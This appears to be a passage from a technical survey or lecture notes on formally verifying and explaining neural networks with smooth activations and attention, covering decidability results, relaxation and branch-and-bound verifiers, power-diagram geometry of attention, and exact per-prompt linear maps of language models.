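A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always terminates with the right answer. Verifying a ReLU network is decidable because there are finitely many activation patterns and we can check each one with a linear program. A smooth network cannot be split into finitely many linear cases in this way.

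The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison is true. His result covers networks made only of polynomials. In the 1950s he asked whether an algorithm can still do this when the statements may also contain eˣ. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists the answer as still unknown. If the statements may contain the sine function and the constants π and ln 2 as well as eˣ, the problem is undecidable.

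Isac and colleagues proved that Tarski's problem is equivalent to verifying networks with four activation functions: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a little-used function equal to ln(ReLU(x) + 1). An algorithm for either problem would give an algorithm for the other.

In one direction, a verification query is simple to translate into a statement of the kind Tarski asked about, because y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, and similar equations describe tanh and NLReLU.

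The other direction has to express multiplication and exponentials using only network units. The key step is to build the logarithm. A query may ask for a number a with sigmoid(a) = x, which gives access to the inverse of the sigmoid, and likewise to the inverse of tanh. For x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

because the first two terms equal ln x − ln(1 + x) and the third adds ln(1 + x) back. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. Logarithms then give products, since c = ab for positive numbers exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. They also give the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and an earlier theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie shows that deciding statements about this restricted exponential is enough to solve Tarski's problem.

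The second direction needs NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues leave removing this requirement to future work. For networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but a negative answer would not tell us whether it is decidable. The theorem is not stated for Swish or GELU. The translation extends easily to Swish, because y = x · sigmoid(x) means (eˣ + 1)y = xeˣ. It does not extend directly to GELU, because GELU uses the normal cumulative distribution function Φ, an integral with no formula in terms of exponentials, but it covers the common approximation x · sigmoid(1.702x).

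Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) show in *Verisig* that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture implies, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations beyond those that follow from eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ. It matters when a network's largest output exactly equals the bound being checked. For example, to check that the output stays below 1, an algorithm can calculate enough digits to tell a largest output of 0.999 or 1.001 from 1. But if the largest output is exactly 1, calculating more digits can never rule out a slightly smaller value. Under the conjecture, every such equality has an algebraic cause that an algorithm can find.

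Ivanov and colleagues also prove decidability without the conjecture for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. Their proof requires eᵇ to be rational for every hidden-layer bias b, with a similar condition on the limits of the inputs. Because eᵇ is irrational for every nonzero rational b, a bias stored as an ordinary decimal fails the condition unless it is zero, though they call these assumptions mild.

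### Verification with a tolerance

Ties stop mattering if the verifier may make small errors. In the relaxed problem stated in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026), the verifier must answer "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within δ of the forbidden set, and "no" if every allowed input keeps it more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. A "no" still proves the property, but a "yes" may be a false alarm, since the output may come close to the forbidden set without entering it.

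This problem is decidable because the slopes of these networks are bounded. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if its output never changes by more than some constant L times the change in its input. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax and any composition of them have this property. If a network has one input between 0 and 1 and L = 10, evaluating it at the midpoints of 50 equal intervals finds its largest output to within 0.1. With 784 inputs, the same grid would have 50⁷⁸⁴ points. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) use Lipschitz continuity in a search that needs fewer evaluations and adapts to the outputs it has already computed.

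The relaxed problem is NP-complete for both smooth and ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues credit Ruan and colleagues with this result for Lipschitz-continuous activations. Bournez and colleagues prove a version for networks with only six units per layer. Their theorem covers ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, GELU and Swish, but not softmax or attention.

The proof that the problem is in NP uses an input written to a limited number of digits as the certificate for a "yes". The checker computes the network's output to within δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 3δ/2 of the forbidden set. This threshold separates the two cases, because the computed distance is at most 5δ/4 for a true "yes" and more than 7δ/4 for a true "no". Rounding errors can grow exponentially with depth, but the number of extra digits needed to control them grows only polynomially.

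The problem is NP-hard because a smooth network can approximate a ReLU network. For example, Swish(kx)/k approaches ReLU(x) as k grows, with an error of at most 0.28/k. A fast verifier for Swish networks could therefore answer hard queries about ReLU networks, provided the approximation error is small compared with δ.

Isac and colleagues show that the tolerance also makes sense for properties with several conditions, because a few extra units can combine the conditions into one output. For instance, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) is at least 0 exactly when a and b are both at least 0. The open question about exact verification matters little in practice, because it concerns properties that hold or fail with no margin, and verifiers that run in floating-point arithmetic cannot settle many of those for ReLU networks either.

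Piecewise linearity does not always ensure decidability either. Bournez and colleagues prove that even a ReLU network with four units per layer can simulate any computer program if it can feed its output back into itself any number of times. It is therefore undecidable whether such a network ever reaches a given set of outputs.

### Soft regions

Balestriero and Baraniuk relate smooth units to the max-affine splines of ReLU networks by replacing the selection of a single piece with a weighted average of the pieces. A ReLU unit with input u outputs one of two pieces, 0 or u. With weight t on u and 1 − t on 0, the weighted average is tu. ReLU corresponds to the t between 0 and 1 that maximises tu, which is 1 for positive u and 0 for negative u, so the output is max(0, u).

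Now add the *entropy* of the choice,

H(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t),

which is zero when t is 0 or 1 and largest when t is ½. The new t maximises

λtu + (1 − λ)H(t),

where λ sets the balance between picking the larger piece and spreading the weight. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so λu = (1 − λ) ln(t/(1 − t)), and solving for t gives

t = sigmoid(λu/(1 − λ)).

The output tu is therefore Swish with β = λ/(1 − λ). It equals u/2 at λ = 0 and u · sigmoid(u) at λ = ½, and it approaches ReLU as λ approaches 1. The same change turns max-pooling into an average with softmax weights, so at λ = ½ two pixels with values 0 and 1 give 0.73 instead of 1. GELU is also a mixture of 0 and u, but its weight on u is Φ(u), and producing that weight would require a penalty other than entropy.

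For a whole network, each activation pattern receives a weight equal to the product of its units' weights. In the Swish network at (1, 0.5), both hidden units receive 0.5, so each is "on" with weight 0.622. The four linear models of the ReLU network then combine as follows:

| Units on | Weight | Linear model's output at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 0.387 | 1 |
| h₁ only | 0.235 | 1.5 |
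| h₂ only | 0.235 | 0 |
| neither | 0.143 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.811, which equals the Swish network's output up to rounding. Averaging the formulas themselves gives 0.622x₁ − 1.867x₂ + 1.122. The detached Jacobian gives the same formula because it holds each unit's weight at its current value. In Balestriero and Baraniuk's statistical model, the products are true joint probabilities only if the units' weight vectors are orthogonal, but the arithmetic is valid either way.

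The averaged formula equals the network's output only at the input it was computed for. Its coefficients change with the input, and every activation pattern has some weight at every input, so there are no boundaries or inequalities that define where a formula applies. The coefficients also differ from the gradient, (0.74, −2.22). In a ReLU network the two are the same, which is why FullGrad's terms add up to the output. For the Swish network at (1, 0.5), those terms add up to 0.870, but the output is 0.811. A network with non-negative weights after the first layer is guaranteed to be convex with ReLU but not with Swish, because Swish dips below zero before it rises.

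In return, explanations change gradually with the input. When the input moves from (0.8, 0.79) to (0.8, 0.81), the ReLU network's weight on x₁ jumps from 1 to −1, while the Swish network's averaged weight moves from 0.36 to 0.35. The soft weights also show how close each unit is to its switching point, which an on/off pattern leaves out.

Black and colleagues suggest using soft regions to extend their polytope lens to GELU and Swish. However, their best evidence came from counting the polytope boundaries between images, and soft regions have no such boundaries.

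### Replacing curves with straight pieces

Another response is to replace the smooth network with a piecewise linear one, explain that exactly, and bound the difference. ReLU is the obvious substitute for GELU and Swish. For positive x, the difference between ReLU and Swish is

x − x · sigmoid(x) = x/(1 + eˣ),

and it has the same size at −x. It is largest at x = 1.28, where it equals 0.28. For GELU, the difference is x(1 − Φ(x)), which peaks at 0.17 when x = 0.75. ReLU is never below either function.

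These errors grow as they pass through later weights. Take a network with two layers of one unit each,

y = Swish(5 · Swish(x)).

Replacing the first Swish with ReLU causes an error of up to 0.28. The weight multiplies that error by 5, and replacing the second Swish adds up to 0.28 more, so the total error is at most 1.67 (calculated from unrounded values). The actual error can come close to this bound. At x = 1.28, the first Swish outputs 1.00 and the network returns 4.97, while the first ReLU outputs 1.28 and its network returns 6.40, a difference of 1.43. With five layers and a weight of 5 between each consecutive pair, the bound is about 218.

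In a wider layer, the multiplier is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit.

More pieces make the substitute more accurate. A straight line joining two points on the Swish curve whose inputs differ by w is within w²/16 of the curve between them. Sixteen pieces of width 0.5 cover the range from −4 to 4 with an error of at most 0.016, and halving the width divides the error bound by four. But with 16 pieces, each unit has 16 states instead of two, so N units allow up to 16ᴺ patterns.

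Ivanov and colleagues compared piecewise linear approximation with Verisig, their system that leaves the sigmoid curved. Verisig relies on the fact that if g starts at ½ and changes at the rate ug(1 − g), it reaches sigmoid(u) after one unit of time. This turns each layer of the network into a stage in a process that evolves over time, and existing tools can enclose all the values that process may reach. The piecewise linear approximation was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew in proportion to the number of layers.

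### Relaxation and branching

A global bound such as 0.28 is looser than necessary when a unit receives only a narrow range of inputs. Verifiers therefore bound each unit's activation function between two straight lines chosen for that unit's input range. For inputs from −1 to 1, for example, Swish(u) lies between 0.5u and 0.5u + 0.23.

The sigmoid is harder to enclose because it curves upwards below zero and downwards above it. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) derives a formula that gives a tangent line's intercept from its slope. An optimiser can then choose the slope that gives the best bound on the network's output.

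If the lines are too loose to prove a property, the verifier can split a unit's range in two and draw new lines on each half. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to smooth functions in this way. Its method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2023 and 2024 competitions.

Splitting is less effective for smooth activations than for ReLU. On the range from −1 to 1, the largest gap between the bounds on a ReLU is 0.5, and splitting the range at 0 removes it completely. For Swish, the same split reduces the gap from 0.23 to 0.05, and further splits shrink it but never to zero. In principle, enough splits will prove any property that holds with a margin, but the process may never end for a property that only just holds.

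GenBaB begins by working backwards from the output. It replaces each layer with its linear bounds until it has a lower bound of the form A · x + c on the predicted class's lead. If every input can change by up to ε from x₀, the lowest value of this formula is

A · x₀ − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …) + c.

If this value is not positive, GenBaB chooses a unit to split and a point at which to split it.

The middle of the range is often a poor place to split a curved function. Before verification, GenBaB therefore goes through many possible ranges and, for each one, finds the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides. It stores these points in a lookup table, which took 49 seconds to build for a sigmoid network and 82 seconds for a GELU network. To choose which unit to split, it estimates how much each possible split would raise the final bound, and it saves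 time by reusing linear bounds that express each unit directly in terms of the network's inputs.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers for CIFAR-10, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. For each network, they used 100 images that a basic verifier could not prove and for which an attack found no counterexample. The table gives the number of images proved for networks with four layers:

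| Activation | Units per layer | Without branching | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Sine | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine | 500 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 500 | 27 | 39 |

The choice of splits mattered most for the sine function. A simpler version of GenBaB, which split ranges in the middle and chose units by a rule adapted from ReLU networks, verified only 9 of the 100 images for the smaller sine network. For the larger GELU network, it verified 39, the same number as GenBaB.

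These networks were trained against adversarial examples. Without that training, proofs would require a much smaller ε. On two of eight MNIST networks from earlier work, branching verified no additional images. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose, possibly because those networks were not trained for robustness.

GenBaB also handled a network that plans the output of electric power plants, where the property being verified contains sines and products. It proved 22 of the 23 queries, and an attack found a counterexample to the other. Without branching, the verifier proved 16.

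Soundness is still a problem in practice. An earlier paper reported proofs for 96 of 100 images on one of the MNIST networks. Shi and colleagues found counterexamples for eight of the 100, so at least four of the reported proofs must be wrong.

### Sufficient explanations without a complete verifier

As with VeriX, sufficiency requires only a sound verifier, so sufficient explanations are still available for smooth networks. Minimality requires a complete verifier, and without one an explanation may include unnecessary features.

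For example, suppose the Swish network predicts "positive" when y is above 0, the input is (1, 0.5), and a freed feature can take any value from 0 to 1. If x₂ stays at 0.5, both hidden units receive the same number, u = x₁ − 0.5, and y = Swish(u) + 0.5. Then y is never below 0.31, so x₂ alone is sufficient.

A crude verifier that treats the two units as independent can only bound each output between −0.19 and 0.31. Its lower bound on y is 2(−0.19) − 0.31 + 0.5 = −0.19, so it cannot prove that x₁ is free to vary. It keeps x₁, then keeps x₂ because (1, 1) is a counterexample, and returns both features. A verifier that uses linear bounds obtains y ≥ 0.19, drops x₁ and returns x₂ alone.

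A verifier that always solves the problem with tolerance δ would restore a weaker form of minimality. For every feature in the explanation, some allowed change would flip the prediction or come within 2δ of doing so. ReLU allows true minimality in principle, but this advantage disappears on large networks, where verifiers run out of time.

### Each guarantee under smooth activations

| Guarantee for ReLU networks | Status with sigmoid, GELU or Swish |
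|---|---|
| Pointwise equality | Holds, for the tangent and for the averaged linear model |
| Regional equality with a linear model | Lost, unless the whole network is linear |
| List of linear regions | Lost, because there are none |
| Exact integrated gradients from breakpoints on a line | Lost; numerical integration leaves an error |
| Exact Shapley values from all 2ⁿ feature sets | Holds when each set's value needs finitely many runs of the network |
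| Verified property | Holds whenever a sound verifier finds a proof |
| Complete verification with a tolerance | Possible, and NP-complete as for ReLU |
| Complete verification without a tolerance | Unknown in general; possible for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Error bound | Holds, but can grow exponentially with depth |
| Sufficient explanation | Holds |
| Minimal sufficient explanation | Not guaranteed; some features may be unnecessary |
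| Certified circuit | Still faithful within its tolerance, but may contain unnecessary components |

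## Why is attention not piecewise linear, and what can still be proved about it?

Straight lines can closely enclose a smooth activation function because each unit's curve depends on a single number. Attention is harder to enclose this way because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and the product of two such quantities is curved even when each is linear.

### Where the nonlinearity comes from

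Suppose two tokens are single numbers, a and b, and the query, key and value weights are all 1, so each token is its own query, key and value. Token a's scores are a² for itself and ab for b. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and the output is the weighted average of a and b. The query–key product, the softmax and the product of attention weights and values are each nonlinear, so making one of them linear leaves the other two nonlinear.

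For example, suppose ReLU replaces softmax, so that the weights are ReLU(a²) and ReLU(ab). For positive a and b, ReLU changes nothing, and the output is

a² · a + ab · b = a³ + ab².

Each term multiplies a query, a key and a value, so each doubling of both tokens multiplies the output by eight. The output is 2 when both tokens are 1, and 16 when both are 2. A piecewise linear function cannot keep growing like this, because it has finitely many pieces and follows a straight line beyond the last breakpoint in any direction.

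*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) cites an exact verification method from 2023 for transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax. The method relies on a solver for quadratic constraints because attention still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values.

Normalisation is nonlinear because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Root-mean-square normalisation divides a vector by r, the root mean square of its entries. If the vector has two entries, the result always has length √2, so it lies on a circle. When the input moves along a straight line that misses the origin, the output follows an arc, whereas a piecewise linear function would trace a chain of straight segments. Holding r constant makes normalisation linear. The gated feed-forward layers of many recent models add another product.

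### The circle example

*Hard attention* gives all the weight to the token with the highest score, which removes the curvature of the softmax. The output is then linear in each region where the choice of token stays the same, but the boundaries of these regions can be curved.

Let a and b be two points in the plane, again with identity weights. Token a attends to b when a · b is greater than a · a. Completing the square turns this condition into

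‖a − b/2‖² < ‖b‖²/4.

For a fixed b, token a therefore attends to b exactly when it lies inside the circle whose diameter runs from the origin to b. If b is (2, 0), the circle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1:

| Token a | Score for itself | Score for b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9), inside | 1.81 | 2 | b = (2, 0) |
| (1, 1.1), outside | 2.21 | 2 | a = (1, 1.1) |

The output is the constant b inside the circle and a itself outside, so each formula has regional equality. But the regions are not polytopes, because no finite list of linear inequalities describes a disc, and the region outside is not convex. A linear program can search a ReLU network's regions exactly, but not these. The output also jumps at the boundary, whereas in a ReLU network only the slopes can jump. Near (1, 1), for example, the output changes from about (1, 1) to (2, 0).

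If b also varies, the boundary a · b = a · a is a quadratic surface in the four coordinates of the two tokens. Su and Liu (2026) note in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* that the boundaries in self-attention are generally quadratic because both queries and keys depend on the input.

Softmax removes the jump, but the output is no longer linear in any region. Without the division by √d, the weight on b is sigmoid(a · b − a · a), which falls gradually from 0.55 at (1, 0.9) to exactly ½ on the circle and 0.45 at (1, 1.1).

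### Flat boundaries when the keys are fixed

The boundary in this example is curved because token a supplies both the query and one of the keys. If the keys are fixed and only the query q varies, key kⱼ scores higher than key kₗ when q · kⱼ > q · kₗ, which is linear in q. Hard attention then divides the query space into convex, flat-sided cells. Fixing the keys is natural in cross-attention, where queries and keys come from different sequences, but artificial in self-attention.

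Su and Liu prove that the cells form a *power diagram*. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several sites, while a power diagram first subtracts a weight from each squared distance. Here the sites are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths:

‖q − kⱼ‖² − ‖kⱼ‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q · kⱼ.

Since ‖q‖² is the same for every key, the key with the largest dot product has the smallest value. Longer keys have an advantage, and some keys never have the highest score outright. For example, with keys (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−2, 0), one of the outer two always scores at least as high as (1, 0). If all the keys have the same length, the cells form an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

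The cells also give an exact result about ordinary attention. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so key kⱼ receives the most attention throughout its cell, though its share may still be small. Zhang and colleagues used this preservation of order in their proofs about GPT-2's repeated-word heads.

### Counting regions with tropical geometry

*Tropical geometry* uses an arithmetic in which taking the maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. A polynomial in this arithmetic is a maximum of linear functions, like the max-affine splines that describe ReLU and max-pooling. The link to attention is the log-sum-exp function of the scores s₁, …, sₙ,

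τ ln(e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(sₙ/τ)),

where the *temperature* τ controls how sharply softmax favours the highest score. None of the n terms exceeds that of the highest score, so log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most τ ln n, and it reaches this limit when all the scores are equal. As τ approaches 0, the error disappears and softmax becomes a hard choice. Ordinary attention, with scores already divided by √d, has τ = 1. For 1,000 tokens, the error can then be as large as 6.9.

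*The Geometry of Thought* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that self-attention becomes a tropical matrix product in the sharp limit, and interprets it as a shortest-path algorithm. But a tropical product differs from hard attention with ordinary values. If two tokens have scores 3 and 1 and values 0 and 5, hard attention returns 0, the value of the higher-scoring token. The tropical product adds each value to its score and returns the larger sum, 6.

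Su and Liu show that fixed values drop out of the logarithmic limit. To get a useful tropical formula for the output, they had to let the values change exponentially as the temperature falls. The formula therefore does not describe a trained model whose temperature is lowered while its values stay fixed. *Tropical Attention* (2025) instead builds tropical arithmetic into the network, which makes its attention piecewise linear.

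Su and Liu also count the linear regions of an idealised transformer with zero temperature, rescaled values, ReLU and no normalisation. Only one query token varies, and the keys in every block stay fixed. For N tokens, H attention heads, L blocks and token vectors of length d, the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to

N^(mL), where m is the smaller of H and d − 1,

as N increases and the other quantities stay the same. Each head chooses among N tokens, so H heads have up to N^H combinations, and each block can divide the existing regions again. With 512 tokens, one head has at most 512 cells, while eight heads could in principle have 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹.

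The count includes only changes in which token has the highest attention score. Counting every change in ranking would inflate the result, because three tokens can be ranked in six ways but there are only three possibilities for which one comes first. As with ReLU networks, reaching the maximum number of regions requires specially constructed weights, and Su and Liu do not study how many regions trained models have.

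For ordinary softmax, they bound the error of treating attention as a hard choice. If the winning score leads every other score by at least δ, the output differs from the winning value vector by at most

D(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ),

where D is the largest distance from that vector to any other value vector. With 100 tokens, τ = 1 and a lead of 10, the error is at most 0.0045D. With a lead of 2 the bound is 13D, which is useless because the output can never be more than D away.

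Real attention can be far from a hard choice. In the small transformer of Gross and colleagues, a token 50 competing with three copies of 49 received about 53% of the attention. Its score leads theirs by ln 3.4, or about 1.2, so the bound is 0.88D. For 1,000 tokens, an error below 0.01D requires a lead of about 11.5. Closer to a boundary between cells, the piecewise linear description may be inaccurate even though it identifies the highest-scoring token correctly.

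### Laguerre cells in language models

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) applies power diagrams, also known as Laguerre–Voronoi diagrams, to what a language model has learned. The model's final layer computes a logit Wⱼ · h + bⱼ for each token j, where h is the last hidden vector. The vectors h for which a given token has the highest logit form a flat-sided cell. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept, such as "dog", as the cell of its token, and a category, such as "pet", as a union of cells.

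This description of the final layer is exact, but every linear classifier has such cells. As with the polytope lens, only experiments can show whether the cells match human concepts.

Ma and Wolfinger also claim that one cell contains another when a "domination score" is positive. This can't be right, because each hidden vector has only one highest logit (apart from ties), so the cells do not overlap. Suppose h is a single number and two tokens have logits 2h and h. The first token's domination score over the second is 0.5, but the first has the higher logit when h is positive and the second has the higher logit when h is negative.

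Without biases, the score of token j over token i is

½(Wᵢ · Wⱼ − Wᵢ · Wᵢ).

This is half the difference that determined the result in the circle example, with Wᵢ as a and Wⱼ as b. A positive score shows only that j has a higher logit than i at one point, the centre assigned to i's cell.

The score may still be a useful statistic. Ma and Wolfinger tested whether the score from a category word to members of that category was higher than its score to random tokens. In the language model Phi-2, this held for 73% of animals, 88% of plants, 72% of events and 59% of words for cognition. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92%, 90%, 56% and 45%. The test compares true members only with random tokens, so a measure of how related two words are might also do well.

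They also tested how well a linear classifier could separate categories using different representations of the words. For animals and plants in Phi-2, the error was 11.1% with their representation and 12.1% and 14.5% with two alternatives. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the alternatives had a lower error than theirs, 8.7% compared with 10.8%.

For the inner layers, Ma and Wolfinger prove piecewise linearity only when the input is a single token. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention step is linear. The proof also assumes piecewise linear activation functions. For GELU and Swish, they substitute ReLU networks that come arbitrarily close on a dataset, but they don't bound the error for any actual model.

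This argument has a gap, because normalisation does not in general preserve the regions, although Ma and Wolfinger remark that it does. After a residual connection, a later unit may receive a sum such as x₂ − x₁/r, where r is the root mean square of x₁ and x₂. The unit switches on along the curve x₂ = x₁/r, so the region boundary is not flat.

When there are several tokens, each attention update can be split into the part that the token would produce alone and a displacement caused by the other tokens. Adding the displacements back reproduces the original calculation, so the split has pointwise equality. The *Geometric Lens* uses this split to read a hidden vector by removing the displacements from all later layers and recording which token the model then predicts. The result is definite, but it describes an altered network in which later layers cannot use the context.

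Ma and Wolfinger tested the lens on prompts that describe a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, and then ask which city the Louvre is in. The models usually named one of the swapped cities. Ma and Wolfinger used the lens to read the hidden vector at layer 20 in four models, with sets of prompts about Paris, London and Berlin. The lens recovered the correct city more often than two existing methods in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Its success rate ranged from 6% to 61%. These results are evidence that the lens can find useful information, but they do not prove that the hidden vector has the meaning the lens assigns to it.

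### Bounds on products, softmax and normalisation

A verifier does not need linear regions if it can enclose every step between simpler bounds. For a product qk, suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Since (q + 1)(k + 1) and (1 − q)(1 − k) are never negative, two lower bounds follow:

qk ≥ −q − k − 1

qk ≥ q + k − 1

Each bound is a plane that lies on or below the curved surface of the product. The product is 1 at both q = k = 1 and q = k = −1. At q = k = 1, the second plane is exact and the first is at −3. At q = k = −1, the first plane is exact and the second is at −3.

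In 2020, Shi, Zhang and others extended linear bounds to transformers, choosing the bounding plane the same way for every product. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, another verification method for transformers.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes. The larger of two bounds L₁ and L₂ is

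L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁),

which is tighter than either plane but no longer linear. Since ReLU(x) is at least αx for any α between 0 and 1, this expression is always at least (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, which is a plane again. Setting α = 0 gives the bound from 2020. Liu and colleagues choose α for each product either by a simple rule or by gradient descent on the final margin between classes. Every α in the range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can make the proof fail but can't make it wrong.

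A verifier often has only an interval for each softmax score, and it must find the smallest possible value of c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ, where the p's are the attention weights. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve this problem exactly. If all scores but one are fixed, the weighted sum only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so the sum reaches its minimum with every score at one end of its interval.

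This leaves 2ⁿ combinations, but only n + 1 of them need checking. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards its coefficient, so the tokens with the smallest coefficients should have their highest scores and the others their lowest. For example, let the coefficients be 0, 1 and 4, and let each exponentiated score lie between 1 and 2:

| Tokens at their highest score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
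| none | 5/3 = 1.67 |
| coefficient 0 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| coefficients 0 and 1 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| all | 10/6 = 1.67 |

The exact minimum is 1.20. Bounding each attention weight separately gives only 1.00, because the separate bounds don't require the weights to add up to one.

No method that uses only the coefficients and the separate intervals can prove a better bound. But the true scores usually can't vary independently. In the circle example, both a · a and a · b depend on a, so some combinations of scores in the two intervals never occur. The exact minimum over the intervals may therefore be a loose bound for the network.

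Normalisation causes similar losses. Suppose a vector has entries x₁, between 1 and 3, and x₂ = 1. Its root mean square r lies between 1 and 2.24, and x₁/r actually lies between 1 and 1.34. Bounding x₁ and r separately gives a wider range, from 0.45 to 3. No entry of a normalised vector with d entries can exceed √d in absolute value, which lowers the upper limit to 1.41. However, if r can come close to zero, a small change in the input can still produce a large change in the output.

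### What transformer verifiers can prove

Liu and colleagues tested their bounds on transformers that classify the sentiment of film and Yelp reviews. Their standard models had one, two, three or six layers, eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512. These models used ReLU and a simplified normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation. They also tested TinyBERT, which has four layers. Across ten models and 1,400 tasks, they searched for the largest change to one word's vector that provably preserved the prediction.

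For one layer, the certified distances were close to those obtained with the 2020 bounds. For six layers, they were up to 1.8 times as large with the simple rule and up to 3.6 times as large with optimisation. For TinyBERT, they were up to about 2.7 times as large. These are the best results, and the new bounds did worse on a few tasks. A certified distance covers the replacement of a word with a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within that distance of the original word's vector.

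Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested their softmax bound on image models with a single attention block, allowing every pixel to change by up to ε. The table gives the share of images certified:

| Model | ε | Standard linear bounds | With exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
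| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The MNIST percentages include only images that the model classified correctly. A full block also has a residual connection and a feed-forward part. For these models, the method keeps either the new bound or the standard one, whichever is better.

On selected small attention blocks, the new method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial. A verifier that optimises its linear bounds took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds. In one of these settings, the new method certified 62.5% of cases, while branch and bound certified 50% with a limit of 600 seconds. The speed advantage is smaller for full blocks, where bounding the other steps takes most of the time.

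These experiments do not cover deep transformers with layer normalisation, and the reported proofs do not account for floating-point rounding.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that work on large language models usually aims for other guarantees. Some methods certify a filter placed around the model, while others give statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts or enforce rules while the system runs. These guarantees can be useful, but they do not cover the worst-case behaviour of the transformer itself.

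### Verified explanations of transformer predictions

Any sound transformer verifier can certify sufficient explanations. For a sentiment classifier, the deletion algorithm would need one query per word, or 20 queries for a 20-word review.

These queries would be much harder than the tests above. Liu and colleagues changed one word by a limited distance, whereas a short explanation has to leave most words free at once. If any replacement is allowed, each free word can also change by a much larger distance. With loose bounds, many words would then stay fixed, and the explanation might be much longer than necessary.

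## Can a language model be written as an exact linear map for one prompt?

For a given prompt, the quantities that make attention, normalisation and gated layers nonlinear have definite values. If we hold some of them at those values, only linear steps remain, and the model becomes a linear map that returns the same output for that prompt. Golden (2025) computed such maps for models with up to 14 billion parameters in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. However, many other linear maps also return the same output for that prompt.

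### From image denoising to language models

The idea comes from work on removing noise from photographs. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) wrote the output of a ReLU denoiser near a given noisy image y as A·y + b. At the noise levels used in training, b was small. At higher levels, b grew sharply and the results became much worse, so they removed every additive constant from the network. A bias-free network trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, still worked well at 90.

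Without constants, the output is A·y, so each cleaned pixel is a weighted sum of the noisy ones. Mohan and colleagues found that the weights average over smooth areas without crossing edges, and over larger areas when the noise is stronger.

They also took the *singular value decomposition* of A, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple maps. Each map measures how much of the input lies along one direction (a right singular vector), multiplies that amount by a singular value, and outputs the result along another direction (a left singular vector). Most singular values were close to zero, so the network discards most of the noisy image and keeps a few patterns, which resemble features of the clean picture.

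These networks use ReLU, so A is constant within each linear region. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) still builds on the same scaling argument.

### The detached Jacobian

Many open-weight language models also have no biases in their linear layers. Golden noticed that each of their nonlinear steps is a product in which one factor is linear in the step's input, and that holding the other factor constant makes the step linear:

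| Step | Formula | Held at its current value | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / r | r, the size of the vector | x |
| Swish | x · sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) | x |
| Gated layer | Swish(g) · u | Swish(g) | u |
| Attention | softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V | the attention weights | V |

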